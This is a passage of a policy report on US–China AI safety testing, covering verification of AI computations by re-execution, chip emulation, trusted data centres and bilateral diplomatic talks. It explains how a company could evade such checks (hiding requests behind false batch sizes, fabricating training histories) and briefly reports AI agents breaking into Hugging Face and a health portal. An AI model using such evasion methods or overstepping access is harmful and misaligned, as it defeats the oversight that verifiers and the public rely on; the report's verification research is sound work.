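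The dispute matters to safety testers because their traffic can look much the same. A tester also sends thousands of difficult questions automatically, repeats them and saves every answer, preferably with the model's reasoning. SecBench, one of the cybersecurity quizzes in the first Shanghai study, contains nearly 48,000 questions. AISI's ten runs on The Last Ones could use up to a billion tokens for a single model. A developer might recognise a well-known public benchmark and leave the tester alone, but it would not recognise the private questions that make a test more trustworthy.

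Some of the recommended defences could spoil a test without the tester knowing. The agencies advised American companies to check identities more strictly, watch for unusual use and switch suspected copiers to less capable models. They acknowledged that this could affect legitimate users, according to dpa-AFX's *US Accuses Chinese AI Firms On Theft Of American AI Capabilities* (2026). If a company switched a Chinese institute to a weaker model, the institute might publish that model's scores under the stronger one's name. It could reduce this risk by first checking a few published results, as CAISI did with V4, but that would not catch a switch made halfway through the test.

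Companies have reason to be suspicious even of research institutes. Rozen and Vicens (2026), in *US accuses Chinese AI firms of ‘malicious’ copying of AI technology*, cite an earlier Reuters report that Chinese military researchers had trained domestic systems on the answers of American models. An institute could register its tests with the developer in advance, but testing from a distance is meant to avoid that kind of contact.

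### What published weights leave open

A tester who has a published model's weights can measure its hacking skill, refusals and resistance to hijacking, within the limits of the tests, and can keep checking for as long as they like. The results may not apply to the service that most people use, because DeepSeek's own app may run another version of the model or add filters, and a test of the downloaded files would miss both.

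Such tests also do not cover unreleased models. The eight-month gap CAISI reported is between the two countries' best *published* models. Either side may have better models in its laboratories, and a government worried about a rival's military use of AI would care most about those.

Testers also can't reliably work back from a model's weights to the data or the number of chips a company used to train it. The distillation methods in the September advisory would show up in an American company's own account records, but CAISI could test V4 for years without finding out whether DeepSeek had trained it on Claude's answers. To check that, someone would need DeepSeek's training records and a way to confirm that they were genuine.

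## Checking an AI computation by running it again

The most direct way to check a record of an AI computation, such as DeepSeek's training records, is *re-execution*. Inspectors run part of the computation again and compare the result with the recorded one. Re-execution could also confirm that the answers in a joint safety test came from the stated model with the stated settings, which the graders of 2025 mostly had to take on trust. It would not show that the testers had chosen good prompts or graded the answers fairly. There seems to be no public case of rival governments trying it, so the evidence comes from researchers' experiments, many on small models.

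### From a sealed record to a comparison

Suppose an American company says it used a particular model to answer a million questions, and a Chinese institute wants to check that claim. The company is the prover and the institute is the verifier.

The company first saves a file that lists, for each answer, the input, the output and the conditions under which the model ran. It then computes a *hash* of the file, a short string of characters that serves as a fingerprint. Changing a single character in the file changes the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The company gives the institute only the hash. The institute cannot learn anything useful about the answers from it, but the company can no longer alter the file unnoticed.

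The institute then picks some of the records at random. It has to choose after it receives the hash, because a company that knew the choice in advance could make only those records accurate. Someone reruns the model on the chosen inputs, using machines the institute trusts, and the institute compares the new results with the old ones.

Comparing only the text of the answers would be a weak check, since two different models can easily give the same short answer. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes a stricter comparison. While producing an answer, a model calculates far too many intermediate numbers to store. The company could instead store a hash of a small set of them, taken from the model's last layer at the end of a long text. These numbers depend on almost all of the earlier calculation, so the hash would almost certainly differ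 if the company had used other weights or skipped a step. But the hash also differs if a single number is off in its last digit, so even an honest re-run fails unless it reproduces those numbers exactly.

### How many checks are enough

If a share *f* of the records is false, one random check misses the false ones with probability 1 − *f*. After *n* checks, the chance of having found at least one false record is

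*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If 1 per cent of the records are false and the verifier makes 300 checks, it has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, because the chance of finding none is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 0.05.

| Share of records that are false | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

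The total number of records doesn't appear in the formula, so 300 checks work as well for a billion records as for a million, as long as the verifier checks only a small part of them. Checking even a very large company therefore takes little computation. But the method is poor at finding rare violations. If one answer in a million is false, 300 checks have a 0.03 per cent chance of finding a false one. So re-execution suits rules about what a company does on a large scale, such as which model it serves to the public, but would be of little use for finding a single forbidden request.

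The formula also assumes that the checks are independent, which may not be true when servers process several requests together in a *batch*, as they usually do. Cankaya calculates that re-running 50 batches of 64 requests each, or 3,200 in all, would give a 96 per cent chance of catching a company that misreports 0.1 per cent of its records. That holds if the false records are scattered. If the company falsifies whole batches, the verifier has in effect made only 50 checks, and the chance falls to about 5 per cent. The verifier could avoid this by picking one request from each of 3,200 different batches.

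The most important assumption is that the company has recorded all of its work. A verifier cannot detect an unrecorded computation by re-running the records, just as the American cable method for measuring nuclear explosions could not detect a secret test. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mainly by researchers at the think tank RAND, treats this as a separate task, in which the verifier has to establish that the declared work is accurate and that there is no large undeclared work in known or hidden data centres.

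For known data centres, Baker and colleagues suggest measuring how much power the chips draw and checking whether the declared work accounts for it. This is imprecise, because a chip may do anything from under 1 per cent to about 90 per cent of the useful work it could do in theory. To find hidden data centres, a verifier might trace chips from the factory onwards, or rely on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of chips for months. Even for these, they think sensors outside the chips are best suited to agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared work.

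### Why an honest re-run can give a different answer

Computers keep only a limited number of digits and round off the rest, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Imagine a calculator that keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, −100 and 0.04:

(100 + (−100)) + 0.04 = 0 + 0.04 = 0.04

100 + (−100 + 0.04) = 100 + (−100) = 0

In the second line, −100 + 0.04 should be −99.96, but the calculator rounds this to −100 and loses the 0.04. On a computer, (*a* + *b*) + *c* does not always equal *a* + (*b* + *c*).

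*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example in a 16-bit number format that AI chips use. The numbers 65,504, −65,504 and 1 add up to 1 or 0, depending on the order in which they are added, because the format cannot represent 65,503. The paper also reports a short calculation whose correct answer is 0.002. An Nvidia A100 chip gives 0.0020, while an L40S gives 0.

Badash and colleagues tested how the chips add by feeding them sums in which large numbers cancelled out and checking which small numbers survived. The A100's matrix circuits add the first eight products to a running total, then add the next eight. The newer Hopper chips, such as the H100, add all 16 at once and keep one more binary digit. Both cut off surplus digits instead of rounding to the nearest number. The L40S adds in the same way as the A100, so the different answers in the short calculation may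 have come from the software.

The software sets the order of addition in all the larger sums. It divides big matrices into pieces in a way that depends on the software version and the batch size. The same question can therefore produce slightly different numbers depending on how many other people are using the model at that moment.

These differences are reproducible, because the same chip with the same software and batch size adds in the same order every time. Cankaya distinguishes them from a rarer, random kind caused by *atomic* additions, in which many parts of the chip add to one shared total and each contribution is added as soon as it arrives. The order of arrival depends on factors such as temperature and which data are in the chip's fast memory, so nobody can reproduce it.

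Small differences can also grow. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained the same models on three types of Nvidia chip, with the same data order and random seed, and got different weights on each.

### Three answers to the rounding problem

The simplest approach is for the verifier to measure how much honest runs usually differ and accept any result within that range. The prover does not have to change anything, but it can hide small deviations inside it. Cankaya tested how much could go unnoticed when a verifier re-runs work on a different type of chip, mainly by repeating A100 runs on an H100. In the table, 1 is the normal difference between the two chips, so a misreported setting is detectable only if its effect is well above 1.

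| What the prover misreports | Effect when the model reads a prompt | Visible? |
|---|---|---|
| Method of compressing the weights | 26.7 | Yes |
| Software for the model's attention calculations | 10.5 | Yes |
| Batch size | 1.08 | No |
| How many chips share each calculation | 0.90 | No |

Checking for a near match would reveal some substantial changes to the software, but not a false batch size. This gap is serious because a company that understates its batch sizes could be processing undeclared requests. Cankaya says that statistical methods limit how much a cheat can hide, but does not claim that they rule out cheating.

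The second answer is to make the software add in the same order whatever the batch size. According to Cankaya, Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, did this in 2025 and lost about 20 per cent of its speed. DeepSeek built similar software for V4 and claims that it loses very little speed. If DeepSeek is right, companies have less reason to object to the slowdown. But the software then gives the same numbers for every batch size, so the verifier can no longer use them to check the size the company declared. The order may still differ between types of chip.

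As a variant, Baker and colleagues suggest converting the model to calculate with whole numbers. Adding whole numbers involves no rounding, so the order of addition doesn't change the result as long as the totals stay within the range the chip can store.

Cankaya proposes leaving the software unchanged, recording the conditions that determine the order of operations, and reproducing the result exactly. A verifier who reproduces even the rounding errors has confirmed a good deal about the chips and software that produced the result.

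### Identical results on ordinary software

Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that has published proposals for verifying international agreements on AI. The institute has an interest in showing that verification is feasible, but Cankaya has published the code so that others can repeat the experiments. The experiments used rented Nvidia chips and unmodified copies of vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, two widely used programs for running models, without the settings that force reproducible results. The models came from the Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM families, and the prompts were typically 10,000 tokens long.

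Repeated runs matched to the last bit when the following stayed the same:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights, in the numerical format the operator uses
- the way the operator divides the model among several chips
- the versions of all the software, including any custom code
- the size of the batch at each step

Some changes made no difference. Different physical chips of the same type gave the same results, so small manufacturing variations didn't matter. Neither the number of A100s holding the model's layers (one, two or four) nor the content of the other requests in a batch had any effect. With prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, batch size no longer affected how the model processed the prompt, though it could still affect how the model generated its answer.

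Some seemingly minor changes in hardware and software also affected the results. Nvidia's A40 and A100 chips belong to the same generation but gave different results. Moving from version 11.8 of Nvidia's CUDA software to version 12.1 changed the intermediate numbers by 1 to 5 per cent, while moving from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing on the A100. A verifier therefore needs the exact chip type and software version.

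Some models whose weights are stored as whole numbers to save memory were the exception. Kimi K2 Thinking gave different numbers each time it ran. Cankaya traced the cause with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, whose results were reproducible with one conversion routine but not with another, which used atomic additions when converting the stored whole numbers back into floating-point numbers. The variant that Baker and colleagues suggest avoids this by also doing the calculations in whole numbers. Atomic additions have become rare in software for running models, according to Cankaya, and the operator can usually choose another routine.

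Most of the conditions rarely change, so recording them adds almost no overhead, and the batch size adds one whole number per step. Secrecy may be a bigger problem. The verifier needs any custom code the company has written to reproduce the result, and a company that has spent years making its models run faster will not want to show that code to a rival.

### Re-running the work without the prover's chips

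A verifier can most easily meet the first condition by buying the same type of chip. A Chinese institute checking an American company may not be able to, since American rules restrict the export of advanced chips. But the American government may now license sales of H200-class chips to China, and Cankaya found that the H200 and the H100 gave identical results in a test with one small model. An institute that obtained a few H200s could probably re-run work done on H100s, but not work done on newer generations of chips.

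Cankaya's more general solution is an *emulator*, a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates an AI chip down to its rounding errors. It adds numbers in the same groups as the chip and cuts off the same digits. For certain functions, such as exponentials, the chip looks up approximate answers in built-in tables. Cankaya fed every possible 32-bit input to these functions on real chips and saved the answers, which took up four gigabytes for one function. Somebody therefore needs access to each type of chip once, after which a verifier needs only the saved tables.

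In tests with Qwen3-4B, a small Chinese model, the emulator reproduced one of the two main parts of a layer without error on four types of chip: the A100, L40, L40S and H100. It also matched all 71 million numbers that Cankaya recorded from the other main part on a 4,000-token text. The published results list runs through the complete model only for the A100, on texts of 32 and 250 tokens.

The exact matches depend on knowing which routines the chip's software used. Nvidia's standard library chooses among many routines in no obvious pattern, so Cankaya had to catalogue its choices for each type of chip. With texts of 100 tokens on the H100, the library sometimes chose a proprietary routine that the emulator doesn't cover, and 37.9 per cent of the numbers in one step came out wrong. The problem disappeared at 250 tokens. The emulator also doesn't support the *mixture-of-experts* design, which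 most leading models use to send each token through only part of the network. Cankaya read the code of one such model and expects that adding support would require no new kinds of arithmetic. As far as is publicly known, nobody has built an emulator for Huawei's chips, so an American verifier would need another way to check work done on them.

*Hawkeye* supports the main idea, though it covers less of a model. Badash and colleagues reproduced only matrix multiplication, the operation that takes up most of the computing time. Their program matched the chips in all 100,000 random tests on small matrices, but they have not yet built it into a complete model. Cankaya, who relied on measurements by other research groups, found the same two-stage order of addition for the A100 as Badash and colleagues did, so the order is probably right.

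The emulator's main weakness is speed, and estimates of how much it slows the work differ enormously. Cankaya considers a large model that uses 100 billion weights for each token, and answers of 6,000 tokens including the prompt. Re-running 3,200 of these answers in a day would take about three modern server processors at normal speed. Cankaya multiplies this by at least ten to allow for the emulation, which would mean about 30 processors or more. An expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that emulating AI chips multiplies the computing needed by around 10,000, which would mean about 30,000 processors.

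The measured speeds of *Hawkeye* are closer to the pessimistic estimate. On an Apple M4 Pro, a processor for laptops and small desktop computers, the program took between 41 and 53 seconds to multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, or roughly 3 billion operations a second. At this speed, one of Cankaya's 6,000-token answers would take about five days, and 300 of them would keep 100 such computers busy for about two weeks. Badash and colleagues have not yet optimised their program, and a large server processor is much faster than an Apple M4 Pro. A verifier can also wait longer than a customer. A few hundred checks of a large model therefore look practical for a government even at this speed, but checking thousands a day would need a much faster emulator.

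### Checking how a company trained its model

Training is harder to re-run. It can take thousands of chips several months, and each step starts from the result of the previous one, so an early rounding difference affects everything after it. Training software also uses atomic additions more often. Cankaya did not test training, but notes that reproducible alternatives to these additions exist and that DeepSeek already prefers them.

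Srivastava and her co-authors showed in 2024 how two parties with different chips could train identical models. In their scenario, a customer pays a company to train a model and later asks an auditor to repeat the training. The company calculates with 64-bit numbers and rounds to 32 bits after each operation, which removes most of the differences between chips. A few differences remain because a number sometimes falls almost exactly halfway between two 32-bit values, and one chip rounds it up while the other rounds it down. The company therefore records which way it rounded in doubtful cases, and the auditor copies those choices.

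They tested the method by training ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, and by further training GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights, on Shakespeare. All pairings of three types of Nvidia chip produced identical models. Training took the company 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual and the auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. For GPT-2, the rounding records took up about 20 megabytes per step. The auditor needed only a tiny fraction of them, for roughly 20 corrections a step, but the company couldn't know in advance which records those would be.

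The same paper explains how to settle a dispute without a third party repeating the whole training. At regular points in training, called *checkpoints*, the company saves a hash of the model's weights. It then combines the hashes in pairs until one hash stands for the entire run. If the auditor's final hash differs, the two sides compare the hashes for half of the run, then for half of that, and so on until they find the first disagreement. With 1,000 checkpoints, this takes about ten comparisons. A judge then has to re-run only the short stretch of training between two checkpoints.

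This would be useful between rivals because neither side would have to take the other's word about who was wrong. But the models tested were very small. DeepSeek's R1-0528 has almost 6,000 times as many weights as GPT-2. Srivastava and colleagues also left training across many machines for later work. Their auditor repeats the entire training, which for a leading model would cost about as much as the original training.

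For large models, a verifier would have to re-run only parts of the computation, such as the stretches between a few randomly chosen pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. If re-running each stretch from its first checkpoint produces the second, the record has passed a test of what Baker and colleagues call *faithfulness*, meaning that running the declared work produces the declared result.

A faithful record can still mislead. A company might work backwards from a finished model and invent a training history, different from the real one, that gives the right results when re-run. The verifier therefore also has to establish *uniqueness*, meaning that nobody could in practice have produced the record without doing the declared work. Baker and colleagues take both terms from Choi and colleagues' (2023) work on proving which data a company used to train a model.

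Re-running the work cannot show that a training history is unique, so the verifier needs further rules and tests. It could require the company to start from random weights and to use the training data in a random order that the company didn't choose, which makes it much harder to invent a matching history afterwards. It could also test whether each checkpoint performs better on the data it was most recently trained on than on other data, as models often do for a while. Some tests have to cover the whole record, because if a company joined the records of two different runs, a few random checks would almost certainly miss the single point where they meet.

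These defences are not proven. Srivastava and colleagues object that models may not always remember recent data in this way, and that the method of Choi and colleagues covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that there have been few experiments and that someone may find new ways to cheat. They add that a random data order is impossible when a model generates its own training data as it learns, which is common in reinforcement learning. Developers of leading models now use a lot of reinforcement learning, so the best-tested defences are poorly suited to an important part of modern training.

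If these problems could be solved, inspectors could confirm that V4's published weights were produced from the data DeepSeek declared, and then search that data for Claude's answers.

### A data centre that both sides guard

Whoever re-runs a model needs its weights, and usually the inputs too. An American company will not send unpublished weights to a Chinese institute just to let it check a claim about them. Srivastava and colleagues accept that their method works only with auditors whom the company trusts with its weights, and rival governments are unlikely to trust the same auditor.

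One way to avoid sharing the weights is a cryptographic method called a *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets the prover show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. These proofs are still very slow for training. Srivastava and colleagues cite one method that took 22 minutes for a single training step of a model with 10 million weights, compared with about six seconds for their own method.

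Baker and colleagues propose a *trusted cluster*, a small data centre that both sides guard. The verifier supplies the chips, protects them from tampering and operates them, so that it can trust the results. The prover controls the surrounding room and everything that leaves it. Its guards search the operators on their way out, watch what appears on the screens and block radio signals, perhaps by enclosing the room in metal. The weights and records go in, and ideally only a "pass" or "fail" comes out. A model's weights would fill hundreds of gigabytes or more, far too much to leak through a one-word answer.

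Each side has to give its rival access to something it wants to protect. The verifier's machines handle the prover's weights, and a hidden component could store or transmit them. The prover can inspect the machines, but a thorough inspection would require the verifier to disclose how the chips work, and modern chips are too complicated to check easily. The verifier also has to leave its machines in a room that the prover controls, where tampering could change a "fail" to a "pass". Guards can also take bribes, though companies already face that risk in their own data centres.

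A related proposal relies on security features inside the AI chips that encrypt the data and confirm which program ran. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software, but they doubt that today's versions would withstand a determined government. Intel counted 55 weaknesses in its own and AMD's versions of the technology in 2024 alone.

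If the data centre is in the prover's own country, the weights and users' conversations would not have to leave it, which would avoid some of the export and data rules on both sides. But the verifier would have to bring its machines in from abroad. American inspectors who wanted to use advanced AI chips in China would need an export licence for them, and Chinese inspectors would have to persuade an American company to let Chinese machines handle its weights. If emulation were fast enough, the inspectors could instead bring ordinary processors, which are easier to obtain and more familiar to both sides.

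A company has to store its users' requests in case the verifier picks them to rerun, which is a problem because they may include medical records or government secrets. Some companies also promise certain customers not to keep such data at all. Baker and colleagues suggest deleting the data after a few days, or letting large customers keep their own records and produce them when asked.

No government is known to have built such a data centre, and Baker and colleagues list it as work still to do. Even with a working one, the verifier could not tell from a "fail" alone whether the company had cheated or somebody had written down the wrong software version. To find out, the verifier would need to see more of the record, and the company would have to decide how much more to show. Baker and colleagues recommend starting with a request for clarification and moving to more intrusive checks only if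 the answer is unsatisfactory.

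## Exchanges between American and Chinese AI experts and officials

An inspector can ask a rival country to clarify a failed check only if the two countries are already talking. American and Chinese experts have met regularly about AI since 2019, and officials have met on and off since 2024. The experts have jointly written statements, a glossary and reviews of research. The officials have not visibly carried out everything they have announced. There seems to be no public record of any of these meetings leading to a joint experiment or an exchange of unpublished code or models.

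### What the experts have written together

Most of the expert meetings are unofficial dialogues, often called Track II. Participants cannot negotiate for their governments, though some advise officials at home.

| Exchange | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, since October 2019 | Delegations of nearly 40 experts on AI and security | Twelve rounds and a glossary |
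| Geneva meetings, July and October 2023 | OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere; Tsinghua University and other Chinese institutions | No known joint text |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety, since October 2023 | Leading AI scientists from China and the West | Joint statements |
| International AI Safety Report, since 2024 | About 100 experts, with advisers nominated by some 30 governments, including both rivals | Reviews of published research |
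| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | 88 signatories from 11 countries | A list of research priorities |

At the Geneva meetings, Chinese experts met with companies that build leading models. The Financial Times revealed the meetings in January 2024 and reported that the Shaikh Group, a private mediation firm, had convened them with the knowledge of American, British and Chinese officials. The participants talked about the risks of AI and the need to invest in safety research. Nothing suggests that they tested a model together, though they could have discussed how each side tests its own.

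The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has lasted longest, perhaps because private foundations pay for it and neither government has to approve its budget. Its glossary, published in August 2024 and updated in January 2026, gives American and Chinese definitions of the same terms side by side. Joint testers would need something like it because Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. Two teams could agree to run an "AI safety test" and prepare quite different tests.

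The International Dialogues on AI Safety have come closest to addressing the technical problem of checking a rival's claims. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on five "red lines" for AI systems, such as not copying themselves without human approval and not helping anyone build weapons of mass destruction. In Venice that September, they called for research into ways for governments to check developers' test results without exposing secrets. They hoped that states could later use such methods to check each other's claims, including declarations of large training runs. Re-execution is one attempt at such a method. The participants described what a method should do, but they do not seem to have tested one together.

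The meetings included people who could have done more than issue statements. According to China Focus, Shanghai AI Laboratory co-hosted the July 2025 meeting, which dealt partly with deception by AI systems. Working alone, the laboratory had finished testing 18 American and Chinese models about two weeks earlier. Some of the foreign guests could presumably have helped explain why its scores differed from American ones, but they would have had to go through records and settings with the laboratory, and the published result of the meeting was another statement.

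The other two exchanges include Americans and Chinese among many nationalities. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the International AI Safety Report. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University were among the senior advisers to its first full edition, in January 2025, and China nominated a member of the report's advisory panel. The report assesses published research, so its writers don't need access to anyone's models. The Singapore Consensus came out of a conference that Singapore's government hosted in April 2025. It sorts safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems already in use. Its signatories agreed on which topics need research but didn't divide up the work.

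Yaqi Li argues in his China Focus essay that research cooperation between the two countries has "intensified" while cooperation on policy has collapsed. He defines research cooperation as jointly producing technical knowledge, shared vocabulary and risk assessments. His examples support the claim much better for shared vocabulary and risk assessments than for technical knowledge. They include policy reports by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and Concordia AI in Beijing, as well as a workshop at Fudan University in March 2026 where Chinese scholars and the US-based Safe AI Forum compared their countries' regulations. Li has also worked in Fudan's programme on relations with the United States, so he knows these exchanges well but has some stake in their success.

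### Joint papers

Co-written papers are better evidence of joint technical work than meetings are, because co-authors usually exchange data and code. Bucknall and colleagues found that China is the United States' most frequent foreign partner in AI safety research, but Marina Zhang found that collaboration between the two countries in AI as a whole peaked in 2019. It is therefore unclear whether more meetings have led to more joint research.

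Neither figure shows how many joint safety papers report an experiment. The best-known joint paper, *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, reports none. It appeared in *Science* in 2024 and had 25 authors, including Yao and Zhang from Tsinghua and Stuart Russell and Dawn Song from Berkeley. The paper urges companies and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Because it is a policy argument, the scientists could have written it without sharing any code.

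Counts of this kind can also miss joint work because they usually go by the country of an author's employer. A paper by a Chinese doctoral student in California and her American supervisor would count as purely American. If fewer such students come to the United States, some cooperation that the counts never included will disappear.

### One meeting in 2024 and a new start in 2026

Officials began talks on AI later than experts did. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold them in November 2023, and delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. White House and State Department officials led the American side, and a foreign ministry official the Chinese side. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and set no date for another meeting.

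In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Little further cooperation followed until President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to an AFP report in Hong Kong's The Standard. China's foreign ministry then confirmed that Trump and Xi had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said one aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". The two governments can pursue that aim without inspecting each other's models, so it is probably an easier place to start.

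The first session took place in New York on 20 September 2026, during a round of trade talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) names Vice-Premier He Lifeng, Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, as the participants. Despite its headline, the article gives AI a single sentence at the end. China's Commerce Ministry described the session as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported, and said follow-up work would continue there. (Some reports shortened this to the two countries' first AI dialogue, which ignores Geneva.)

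Putting AI into the trade talks gives the subject powerful sponsors who meet often. It also ties AI to tariffs and chips, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. None of the three officials runs a body that tests models, and nothing in the Chinese accounts of the session suggests that CAISI or its Chinese counterpart, CnAISDA, took part.

### The incident channel

Xi visited Washington later that week. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the two sides agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, hold the next round in November and set up a channel to communicate about AI-related incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. The White House also said that both sides had adopted Trump's preferred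 term, but Xinhua kept writing "artificial intelligence". The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

In July, hundreds of AI agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, during a safety exercise. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health data portal. The channel addresses the risk that if an American agent broke into a Chinese hospital's systems, officials in Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack.

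Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that the channel would first require each government to make its own AI companies report serious incidents to it. The two governments would then have to agree, he said, on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. They would probably also need dedicated technical staff, who could work at the existing AI institutes. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the channel to concentrate on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

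Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, described similar plans for November after speaking to people involved in the Chinese negotiations. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What Will China and the US Discuss in November's AI Dialogue?") says the two sides could first discuss what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They could then settle which incidents to report, how fast and with what information, and what should happen if a government fails to report one. The third item, giving China and other countries a fuller part in discussions of AI, is purely diplomatic.

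The first two items would need scientists to decide which behaviour, in a test or in use, shows that a model is out of control. Negotiators from a treasury and a commerce ministry are unlikely to know. Scientists at the 2024 Beijing dialogue had already tried to write down part of the answer. But each government would still have to take the other's reports through the channel on trust. The Hugging Face investigators worked from the agents' messages and reasoning, and neither government has said that it would let the other see such records.

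### Bessent's promise about testing

On 10 November Bessent described the dialogue to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit. He said the two sides "expect to exchange best practices" for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) summarises his prepared remarks the same way. It adds that he did not say whether the incident channel was working yet.

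This is the closest either government has come to promising technical safety work with the other. But "expect" expresses a plan rather than a commitment, and "best practices" could mean anything from a slide presentation to a detailed comparison of testing methods. Chinese evaluators can already read the guidance that the network of AI institutes completed in July, although China isn't a member. They would learn more from talks if American testers covered topics the guidance doesn't, such as how to test agents. Even then, each side would presumably test only its own models, so the two would be coordinating rather than collaborating.

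The idea also has support outside government. In a 2026 Caixin opinion piece, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What Should the China–US AI Dialogue Discuss Next?"), Gilad Abiri argues that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

### What the Shenzhen summit settled

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. In its account of the meeting, Beijing called for coordination on AI safety and for keeping the technology under human control. Trump named AI, farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation, and the two agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's *Доналд Тръмп* ("Donald Trump").

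The next day Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act on its own in major military actions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in the same interview he urged American laboratories to keep their lead, which he called the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

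The military understanding is broader than the one Biden and Xi reached on nuclear weapons, but vaguer. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it appears in no written statement from the summit. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. It is hard to see how anyone could, because a country under attack can't tell from the damage whether a person approved the strike, or how long that person spent looking at a machine's recommendation.

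The summit does not seem to have brought the incident channel closer to operation. In September, Xinhua had reported an agreement to establish it. Two months later, The Straits Times described only an agreement in principle to explore the idea, and said the channel's scope and operation remained unclear.

### The session planned for 27 November

It is uncertain whether the November round took place. VOA had expected it around the time of the summit, and Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported that Bessent said the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen. But the Taiwanese outlet UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("China–US AI Dialogue Takes the Stage") that the two governments had confirmed a later date, "the 27th", apparently of November, and that their teams had been meeting in person and online to settle the agenda and the participants. On 24 November the caption to Abiri's article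 still described the next round as due that month, which suggests that the summit itself did not count as the round.

As of early December, there seems to be no public confirmation that officials met on the 27th, and no list of attendees. Earlier talks became public quickly. Xinhua reported the September session by the next morning. China's Commerce Ministry announced the 23 and 24 November meeting of the two countries' new agriculture working group in Beijing the day after it ended, according to News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). A long silence about the AI session would therefore suggest a delay, although the two sides may have had reasons to meet quietly.

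Relations over technology have worsened. On 1 December, China's Commerce Ministry criticised the new American rule on remote access to chips, as well as Treasury sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets (Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*). If those start-ups are on the Treasury's Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list, Americans can hardly work with them on anything, including safety tests. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

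### Scientists outside the official talks

As of the start of December 2026, the only exchanges that clearly include working scientists are unofficial dialogues, international reports and co-written papers. Only senior politicians and trade officials appear in public accounts of the 2026 government talks. Technical staff may have helped prepare the November session, but neither government has said so.

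The experts and officials have some contact. According to Li, scientists at the International Dialogues also advise their governments. Brookings, which runs the oldest unofficial dialogue, scheduled a public discussion of the official one for 23 November, titled *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026). But Li complains that there is no procedure for putting the experts' work to official use. For example, there is no process for adding the glossary to the standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). He proposes that NIST and its Chinese counterpart, the committee TC260, each appoint a liaison to the unofficial dialogues. NIST also houses CAISI, so its liaison would be close to the people who test Chinese models.

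Li sees a different obstacle in China, where the institutions that work on AI safety are close to the state. CnAISDA includes two research bodies with direct government ties, and a Western co-author may wonder whether a Chinese colleague is giving a personal opinion or the government's. This doubt matters a good deal for a joint statement but less for a test that both sides can repeat, because the score doesn't depend on what the tester is allowed to say.

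Most outside experts expect little from the officials soon. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News, in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete, which makes bold joint action very difficult. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the most realistic aim is a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home.

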